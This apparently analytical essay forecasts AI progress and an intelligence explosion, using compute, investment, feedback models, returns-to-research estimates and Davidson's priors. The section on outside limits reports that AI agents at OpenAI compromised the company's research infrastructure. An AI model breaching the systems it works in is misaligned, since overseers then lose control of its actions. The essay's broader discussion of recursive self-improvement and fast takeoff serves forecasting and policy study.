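Compute can grow only as fast as companies can pay for chips, obtain them, and find the electricity to run them. Factories and power connections take years to build, so over a year or two they can limit compute no matter how much money is available. Over a decade, enough orders will lead suppliers to build more. A short forecast can therefore take these limits as given, but in a long one they can depend on demand for compute.

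Epoch AI's Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, whom Whitfill and colleagues cite, expect compute growth to slow because lead times are getting longer. METR, by contrast, saw no sign that compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, though Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project expects slower growth in training compute and staff to delay its main milestones by roughly six to twelve months, before accounting for AI doing research. These delays are much shorter than those Whitfill and colleagues forecast, partly because the milestones come sooner.

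Export rules are a clearer example of an outside limit. Chinese developers had been able to rent Nvidia's chips in data centres abroad without importing them. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, the Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to at least a year, if it loses this access completely.

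This rule could help researchers study the effect of compute, much as military orders helped them study learning in wartime factories, because it changes how much compute a company has for reasons unrelated to the quality of its ideas. If better algorithms depend on compute for experiments, Moonshot's algorithms should now improve more slowly. Otherwise, its models should suffer only from smaller training runs. The test would be imperfect because Moonshot can also learn from methods that other developers publish, and it is much too early for results.

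A one-time loss of compute also differs from slower growth. If a developer's compute normally grows 3.9-fold a year, losing half of it eventually puts the developer about six months behind, and losing nine-tenths about 20 months behind. If the developer can then expand as quickly as before, the gap stops growing. The pace of progress falls permanently only if the rule also keeps the developer from adding chips at the old rate. At first, a doubling of the time between models could result from either case.

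Even this limit is not completely external. The rule comes from outside both Moonshot and the compute model's equations, but governments restrict AI chips largely because AI has become so capable.

Investment is more clearly part of a feedback loop, because better AI earns more revenue and revenue pays for compute. Suppose hardware gets cheaper at rate p, and spending rises by ρ percent whenever the time horizon rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so take these growth rates as equal. Then

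growth rate of compute = p + ρ · growth rate of compute = p / (1 − ρ)

If p is 30% a year and spending does not depend on AI's progress, compute grows by 30% a year. If ρ is a half, compute grows by 60% a year, because the feedback doubles the effect of cheaper hardware. As ρ approaches 1, the growth rate rises without limit.

At present, however, revenue does not determine spending directly. Epoch AI (2026) reports that AI companies' annual revenues reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025, while some individual data centres under construction cost about as much. Investors are funding this spending because they expect future revenue, so interest rates and investor confidence also affect how fast compute grows. Investment is therefore only partly external. This also makes OpenAI's spending plans hard to use in forecasting a slowdown, because if progress disappoints, the company will probably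 raise and spend less than planned, which would slow progress further.

Spending also can't outgrow the economy forever. Cotra assumes that it stops rising faster than GDP once the largest training run costs 1% of the largest country's output. From then on, each doubling of that economy pays for one doubling of compute, in addition to the gains from cheaper hardware. If GDP grows by 2.5% a year and hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, compute grows by about 35% a year. The compute model's seven-month doubling time would then lengthen to about 31 months.

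## When AI does the research that drives AI

Better AI attracts investment, which pays for more compute. A more direct feedback loop begins when AI systems do the research that makes hardware cheaper and algorithms better. The outside trends that Moravec and Cotra relied on then depend on AI's own progress.

### Moravec's equations

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay, *The coming technological singularity*, that progress would become much faster once smarter-than-human minds were driving it. Vinge expected such minds between 2005 and 2030, mainly because computer hardware had improved steadily. In this account, an outside trend determines when the acceleration starts, and feedback drives it from then on.

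Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put the idea into mathematics. Let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers, and suppose that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, then

dW/dt = 1, so V = exp(t)

Knowledge grows in a straight line and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

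dW/dt = V, so V = 1/(T − t)

and speed becomes infinite at date T. Knowledge has the same effect on speed as before, but each doubling now takes half as long as the last, as in Kremer's population model.

Moravec thought it most realistic for people to keep working while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

Solving this for the time left before infinity gives

time left = D · log2(1 + 1/V)

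where D is the doubling time under human research alone, and V is now also the amount of research computers do relative to people. With a two-year doubling time, infinity is 13 years away when computers do a hundredth as much research as people, 7 years away when they do a tenth as much, and 2 years away when they do an equal amount. In the first case computers have sped up research by only 1%, so anyone watching the trend would think it was still external.

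Moravec admitted that the assumed link between knowledge and computer speed was too optimistic, because new ideas often replace old ones instead of adding to them. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. Any exponent above 1 has this effect, as in Romer's equation for technology, but the exponent changes the timing. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) gives a solution in which an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2 makes the wait ten times as long.

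Sandberg reports that Kurzweil found an exponent above 1 hard to justify theoretically and thought a logarithmic boost more plausible, which would make growth extremely fast but not infinite in finite time. No available data could distinguish such similar equations, so the equations show only that feedback could produce an explosion.

### Solomonoff's model

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published a more concrete model 14 years earlier. In Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the research community consists of a fixed number of people and a growing number of machines. Its size is c, which starts at 1, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Then

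dc/dt = R · x

growth rate of x = A · c

Here R is yearly spending on machines, as a fraction of the initial cost of matching the whole human community. Without the machines, computing power per dollar would double every four years, so A is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the doubling time falls to two years.

Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = A · (c² − 1)/2 + R

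and the squared term makes c infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff's printed dates, which Sandberg repeats, are slightly later than the ones this equation gives:

| Yearly spending, R | Years to infinity, as printed | Years to infinity, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The corrections amount to only weeks. More surprisingly, spending a hundredth as much delays the infinity by only 17 years.

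Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025, a tenth of that cost, makes R equal to 0.1, and the equations reach infinity around 2036. Solomonoff expected them to break down before that, but thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold.

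At this level of spending, the community takes 5.3 years to double in size, another 4.5 to reach ten times its original size, and one more to reach a hundred times. The model reaches infinity six weeks later. If hardware kept doubling in value every four years regardless of how many machines were doing research, the hundredfold growth would take 30 years instead of 11. Still, the first 40 of the forecast's 51 years depend on an outside trend.

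By 2025 AI companies were spending more than a thousand times the $10 million a year that Solomonoff assumed. At that level of spending, his equation reaches infinity within about six months. That did not happen, because having enough hardware for ten thousand brains did not give the companies the equivalent of ten thousand researchers. Solomonoff had anticipated part of this problem when he called the need for a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck.

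The model also assumes that doubling the research community always doubles the pace of progress. Suppose instead that improvements get harder to find as computers get better:

growth rate of x = A · c / x^β

In the long run, machines accumulate roughly as fast as computing gets cheaper, so c rises about as fast as x. Growth therefore accelerates if β is below 1 and slows if β is above 1.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

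Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a simple version of the feedback argument in the 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. If computers double in speed after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, then each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the whole series ends within four years. Yudkowsky later said the central question was how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. His evidence included human evolution, in which a fairly modest increase in brain size had enormous effects.

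Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Hanson agreed that machines able to do human work would make the economy grow much faster, but doubted that one project could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. People had long used computers to design better computers without this happening. Douglas Engelbart's team, which invented the computer mouse in the 1960s, set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, and it did not outpace the rest of the industry. Hanson also thought that most useful ability comes from many separate innovations, which a single project would struggle to produce.

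Yudkowsky replied that all earlier feedback had passed through human brains, which stayed the same while the tools improved. A system that can redesign its own thinking has no such fixed part. This is a real difference from Engelbart's case, but we can't infer from it how hard each redesign would be.

The disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky also affects the choice of pacing variable. If innovation is as dispersed as Hanson believes, AI and the world economy should speed up together, and doublings of world product may still show how close an acceleration is. If Yudkowsky is right, a laboratory could improve its systems enormously while world product barely changed.

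### Do better ideas outrun harder problems?

Current models of AI research concentrate on software, because building chip factories takes years. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. For algorithms they use the same equation as the compute-slowdown model, with research effort R in place of experiments:

dA/dt = q · R^λ · A^(1−β)

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, while λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R therefore rises in proportion to A, and

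growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this ratio the returns to research. If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take only about nine times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so progress slows.

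*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate of r with earlier ones. Two come from the research organisation Forethought, one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and the other by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced two more for Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
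|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Google DeepMind's report finds explosive software growth plausible but the evidence inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

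Tadepalli objects that the standard equation implicitly assumes enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, so that some number of first-year students could do the work of the best researcher in the field. Tadepalli's own model therefore divides AI research into tasks and sets two conditions for an explosion. The computing power needed to run AI has to fall quickly enough, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread ever more thinly over more tasks. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, because otherwise those tasks hold up the rest of the research.

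For the first condition, the efficiency of running AI has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms this is

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

which is barely enough. The second condition looks much easier to meet. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and the resulting measure of returns is about 3.5. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from different periods.

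Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from a single input, the rate at which AI becomes more efficient. One estimate, based on the prices of open models, is 3.2-fold a year, and another, based on training, is 2.7-fold. A third is only 1.1-fold, because it counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. In the study behind it, nearly all of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale. If the third estimate is right, most of the apparent progress in algorithms is due to the growth of compute, and an explosion on a fixed number of chips looks very unlikely.

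### Could compute still hold research back?

Tadepalli's model counts the compute AI researchers need to think, but not the compute they need for experiments. Even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold, a lack of experiments could stop an explosion if extra thinking can't replace them well enough.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally at first, and AI then makes thinking a hundred times as abundant while compute for experiments stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, even unlimited thinking can only double output.

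Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline estimate, the two are strong substitutes, so compute need not prevent an explosion. But compute could remain a bottleneck if progress requires experiments as large as the newest training runs. Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold at full scale.

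For this reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. It finds that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an intelligence explosion. It also finds that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start one, though newer systems are likely getting close.

Full automation could make compute more important as an outside driver. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic expects that if AI systems design their own successors, the pace of AI development will depend entirely on how much compute they have or how quickly they find ways to use it better. The supply of chips could then limit research, even though people no longer would.

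### How far the loop has closed

AI systems already do much of the daily work at leading laboratories. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for each day of human work, up from less than one day before June.

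More code does not mean proportionally more progress. If a task makes up a share f of a job and becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how much the whole job can speed up. If coding is half of a researcher's work, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast, and instant coding would make it only twice as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

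Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found a similar gap among programmers more widely. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised their coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The increases in coding and releases would fit Amdahl's law if coding were about 36% of the work of releasing software.

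AI does best at research when it has a clear score to improve. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic agents that reduced ten measurable faults in small models, with methods that beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

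Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a Claude judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's next step in 64% of them. But when the researcher's step was good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal part of what agents do, and people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

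METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 is more informative, because it measures results rather than activity. Anthropic employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Yet outside forecasters had been too cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

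A doubling of the pace can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the 2024 acceleration to April, around the time reasoning models arrived. AI systems could do far less research then than they can now. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up to AI, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

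Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, progress might settle at the new pace or fall back rather than keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If AI now adds about 0.7 units of progress for every unit that people would make alone, as METR's figures roughly imply, Moravec's equation reaches infinity after only 1.3 more doublings of the old trend. But the equation assumes that the next doubling never gets harder. If r is below 1, AI would speed up progress for a while, and then progress would slow. One year of faster progress is too little to distinguish these cases.

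### Outside limits on a closed loop

Even if AI research became self-sustaining, its effects would still depend on how quickly people and organisations could use the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how quickly AI has effects. They take automated AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

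The gap between coding activity and software releases supports the view that slow organisational change limits growth, as does the long delay between the main inventions in electricity and the rise in American productivity. But this limits the growth of the economy more than the growth of AI's capabilities, so a laboratory's AI could improve quickly while most firms were still adjusting. Organisational change also depends partly on progress in AI, because better and cheaper AI gives firms more reason to reorganise.

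Governments could also impose a pace deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such a wait would make little difference if each generation took years to develop, but it would greatly slow an explosion. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Without a wait, any number of generations fits into a year. With a legally required wait of 75 days between generations, the first ten take almost three years, and there can never be more than about five a year, so calendar time would again drive progress.

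The wait limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves on the last. Developers could also release models in steps so small that no model counts as much stronger than its predecessor, or keep working with older models during the wait.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 suggest that research can shift easily. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

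A company that waits alone also risks losing its lead. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company is in front. On 12 September 2026, when Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, METR was still measuring how much Anthropic had sped up.

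## Dating the next acceleration under different drivers

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) from how long people have tried to build it without success. A forecaster can use this method without knowing what drives AI progress. The report defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. It uses three pacing variables, which give three different answers.

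### Counting failed attempts

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Every year this person learns how much time, labour and compute went into the field, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives a starting point. After N attempts that all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(N + 2). If each year is an attempt, this gives 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the whole period to 2036. But the same rule would have given the field's founders an even chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a number m:

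chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (N + m)

Before any failures the chance is 1/m, so a large m means that the task looked hard from the start. Over several trials, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of success within n trials = n / (N + m + n − 1)

Davidson's central value for m is 300. With 64 failed years by the end of 2020 and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/379, or about 4%.

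If m is 300, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that the effect of failures also depends on the number of "virtual successes", which determines how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. A hundred failures lower a chance of 1/100 to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one virtual success.

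The value of m comes from historical comparisons, and Davidson calls the choice highly subjective. Scientific fields often reach ambitious goals within decades, so Davidson wanted at least a 5% chance of success in the first 50 years, which means m can't be much above 1,000. The lower limit comes from how rarely a technology transforms society. Farming and industry are two cases in 10,000 years, or one every 5,000 years. But Davidson assumed that such a change is twice as likely in a year when technology improves by 2% as in a year when it improves by 1%. Technology improves much faster now than in ancient times, so the chance for a year in the 1950s rises to between 1/130 and 1/40. Measuring history by technological progress instead of calendar time therefore raises the estimate by a factor of roughly 40 to 125, before the calculation includes AI.

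Davidson then changed the definition of a trial. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4% a year, so a 4% increase in research effort counts as one trial. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which makes 2.75 trials a year. If it had grown at that rate since 1956, there would have been 176 failed trials by 2020, with 44 more to come by 2036:

44 / (176 + 300 + 43) = 8.5%

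For compute, Davidson relied partly on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which 1% more researchers helped about as much as 5% more compute. A 20% increase in compute then counts as one trial. Davidson combined this with comparisons to the brain and to evolution, similar to Cotra's anchors.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
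| An increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All approaches combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

Compute gives the highest central figure for the chance of AGI by 2036, mainly because Davidson expected compute to grow quickly, which fits more trials into the same 16 years.

One objection is that research isn't a series of independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. Once research has gone on for a few decades, the two models' estimates of the chance that the next trial succeeds are within a factor of two of each other, because the forecaster can't rule out that only one step is left. This is a good reply as long as the forecaster has no idea how close the field is to success.

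### What has happened since 2021

That condition is much harder to defend now. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the work, Davidson warned that the near-term figures were too high, because the best AI systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 roughly halved the estimated chance of AGI by 2036. But AI systems have since become far more capable and already do much of the daily work at leading laboratories, so the evidence Davidson left out is now a reason to raise the forecast rather than lower it.

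Compute has also grown faster than Davidson assumed. His central assumptions were that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold by 2036, which amounts to 25 trials, and that spending on the largest system would rise to $1 billion. If compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of the range that Whitfill and colleagues cite, there are 7.6 trials a year, so 25 trials take just over three years instead of sixteen.

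The calendar-year version has no input for any of this. Nobody has built a system that meets Davidson's full definition, so six more years count as failures by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%, mostly because less time remains. The 8% reasonably summarized what someone could infer from an outside view in 2021, but using it as a current forecast would be a mistake.

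The forecast date can depend as much on the definition of AGI as on the pacing variable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

### Three models from the end of 2026

To compare pacing variables, we can run three models from the same starting point and change one condition at a time. For world growth, we start from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 forecast. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the rates as 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. We assume that 3.4% is the normal rate and that hardware prices normally halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra and Davidson both assumed for the long run.

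In the doubling-count model, the next growth mode begins after two more doublings of world product. This is the near end of the range of two to five doublings that Erdil thought most likely in 2022 after considering AI, and much earlier than the median of 11 from the historical counts alone. The wait is

2 · ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate)

In the price model, machines that can do nearly any job now cost 100 times as much as human labour. Their cost falls in line with hardware prices, whatever happens to the economy. Wages grow one percentage point more slowly than world product, to allow for population growth. By the threshold formula, the wait is

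ln 100 / (rate at which prices fall + growth rate of wages)

In the compute model, the milestone is an AI system that completes, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year. The starting time horizon is 16 hours, the longest that METR regards as reliably measured. Compute grows 3.9-fold a year until the end of 2028, roughly in line with OpenAI's plans. After that, spending grows only as fast as world product, and the rest of the growth in compute comes from cheaper hardware. The time horizon grows 0.87% for every 1% increase in compute, which reproduces the old seven-month doubling time.

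| Case | Doubling count | Price | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| World growth stays at 3.4% | 2067 | 2041 | 2037 |
| World growth halves to 1.7% | 2108 | 2042 | 2038 |
| World growth doubles to 6.8% | 2047 | 2040 | 2036 |
| Hardware progress slows by half | 2067 | 2054 | 2046 |

The two doublings, the factor of 100 and the working year are illustrative assumptions, so the differences within each column are more informative than the dates. The columns also date different events. The doubling count gives the start of faster growth, the price model the point at which machines become worth buying, and the compute model the arrival of an ability that firms would still need time to use.

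Growth has by far the largest effect on the doubling count. Two doublings take 41 years at 3.4% growth, 82 years at 1.7% and 21 years at 6.8%. The severe scenario in the IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* had world growth of around 2% for two years. In the 1.7% case, growth is slightly slower than that for decades.

In the price model, economic growth affects the timing only through wages. Halving growth lowers wage growth from 2.4% to 0.7% a year, but the price of machine labour still falls by about 28% a year in logarithms, so it crosses the wage only a year later. If hardware progress slows by half, the price takes five years to halve, and the wait for the crossing rises from 15 years to 28.

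In the compute model, the time horizon has to double about seven times. It doubles 3.4 times by the end of 2028, and each later doubling takes 31 months, so the rest take nine years. Slower hardware progress makes little difference through 2028, when most of the growth in compute comes from spending. After that, hardware provides nearly nine-tenths of the growth, so slower progress lengthens each doubling from 31 months to 55.

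The date in the compute model depends heavily on when the spending boom ends. If compute kept growing 3.9-fold a year, the milestone would be four years away instead of 11. At the 129-day doubling time that METR has fitted to the period since 2023, it would be two and a half years away. The spending assumption affects the date about as much as halving hardware progress does.

### Recessions and chip shortages

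The table shows lasting changes. A recession is usually temporary, though it can leave output permanently below its old path. If world product ends up 5% below that path but then grows as before, the acceleration comes about 18 months later in the doubling-count model. The delay is only about two months in the price model, because wages are lower, and about two months in the compute model if budgets also fall by 5%.

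A single bad year matters even less. The fall in world growth from 3.5% to 3.1% between 2025 and 2026 puts the doubling count about six weeks behind. According to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026), an IMF official said growth would have been only 2.5% if countries and companies had not drawn down oil reserves and found other sources of energy. Even that would have delayed the count by less than four months.

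A chip shortage, by contrast, would delay the milestone in the compute model without affecting the doubling count. Suppose that compute does not grow in 2027 and 2028, while world product keeps growing by 3.4% a year. If the shortage only postpones the spending boom, the compute model's milestone is delayed by two years, to 2039. If the boom ends in 2028 anyway, developers never make up the lost growth, and the milestone moves to 2046.

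The shocks may not be separate. The IMF found that AI investment largely offset the damage to world growth in 2026 from the war in the Middle East and high oil prices. It also warned that investors might reconsider how profitable AI will be, which would reduce both investment and asset prices. An oil shock mainly delays the date forecast by the doubling count, but a collapse in AI investment would also delay the date forecast by the compute model. The effect of a recession on the forecast therefore depends on its cause.

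The price model is robust to all this only because it assumes that hardware gets cheaper on its own. If prices fell through learning by doing instead, a collapse in chip orders would delay the crossing in this model too.

### Warning signs

Anyone relying on output figures would get little notice of a sudden acceleration. Erdil estimates that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance, which would now be less than ten years. In Hanson's example, the next mode doubles output every 2.3 weeks. The growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous level in the year before the change becomes noticeable, and by 6% the next year. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

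A 6% rise in the growth rate would take world growth from 3.4% to 3.6%. That increase is smaller than the change between 2025 and 2026, so economists would probably see it as ordinary variation.

Paul Christiano has proposed a test that would be much easier to see. As AI Impacts reports it, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, which would be obvious. But it would be a useful warning only if the acceleration is gradual, and forecasters disagree about whether it will be.

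The price model has better warning signs because prices change long before output does. In the example, the cost of machine labour relative to wages should fall by about a quarter each year. A forecaster could check this for particular jobs and revise the date within a few years if the ratio fell more slowly. The right price is hard to find, since a machine that is cheap but makes costly mistakes hasn't crossed the threshold.

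For the compute model, the best signs are chip orders, power connections and data centres under construction. They show roughly how much compute developers will have over the next year or two, though not what they will achieve with it. They can also be used to test the model, because if compute growth slowed sharply while time horizons kept lengthening at the old pace, something else would have to be driving progress.

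### What policy could change

In the doubling-count model, a government can change the date of the next acceleration only by changing economic growth, so a limit on AI chips would matter only to the extent that it affected world product. This would be a strange result if AI were the expected cause of the acceleration, and it is a good reason not to use the doubling count to judge AI policy.

In the price model, governments can't change the trend, but they can move the threshold. A tax that doubled the cost of machine labour would delay the crossing by

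ln 2 / (0.277 + 0.024) = 2.3 years

The delay is the same whether the tax begins now or just before the crossing. A subsidy for hiring people would work similarly.

Governments have the most influence in the compute model. A rule that limited compute growth to twofold a year in 2027 and 2028 would leave developers with about a quarter of the compute they would otherwise have. If spending then followed the same slow path, the milestone would come about four years later. This assumes that the rule covers every leading developer and that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute.

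A government unsure which model is right could still choose measures that work under several of them. Preparing for job losses is useful whatever causes the acceleration, whereas limiting compute has a large effect only if compute determines the pace.

### Hanson's dates against the record

The dates in two of Hanson's forecasts have now arrived. The CES fit from May 2000 predicted that industry would become the dominant mode in 2020, as the economy approached a doubling time of 6.3 years. In 1998, Hanson cited a median forecast, from an early version of the same research, that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025.

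For 2026, the fitted curve implies growth of

0.08% + 0.515 × 10.9% = 5.7%

in logarithms, or 5.9% a year, where 0.515 is industry's weight in the formula by then. The IMF expects 3.1%. The curve was already too steep before the pandemic. It implies that world product grew 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but by Roodman's figures it only doubled. The simpler sum of exponentials, with its 15-year doubling time, did somewhat better at about 2.4-fold.

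The model's failed assumption was that industrial growth was still speeding up towards almost 12% a year. Christiano had pointed out in the discussion of Erdil's essay that this model, like a hyperbolic one, did not predict the slower growth of recent decades. The 1960 population formula, whose date of 13 November 2026 has also passed, failed in much the same way. Both were fitted to a period of acceleration and kept predicting faster growth after the acceleration had ended.

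The forecast for 2025 was much bolder. A doubling time of one to two years means growth of 41% to 100% a year, and growth has not come close to that. But 2025 was the median date, so the forecast gave about even odds that the transition would come later. The miss should therefore roughly halve our confidence in the forecast relative to a model that ruled out an early transition. Hanson also described the uncertainty as large.

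A better reason for doubt is how much Hanson's dates varied within a single year. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) distinguished a slow mode, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested that the fast mode was about 150 years away, around 2150. The article appeared in the same month as the announcement that a faster mode might arrive within about 50 years. The two dates came from different models, and the gap between them is a fair indication of how much the timing depended on the choice of model.

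The missed 2020 date mostly does not count against doubling counts in general, because it came from fitting a curve to calendar time and concerned a transition that was already under way. A doubling count doesn't forecast a growth rate, so it can't be wrong about one, but it needs one to produce a date. Hanson's dates of 2067 and 2075 used the 6.3-year doubling time, which has since proved wrong. With the same counts and starting point but 3.4% growth, the dates become roughly 2178 and 2204.

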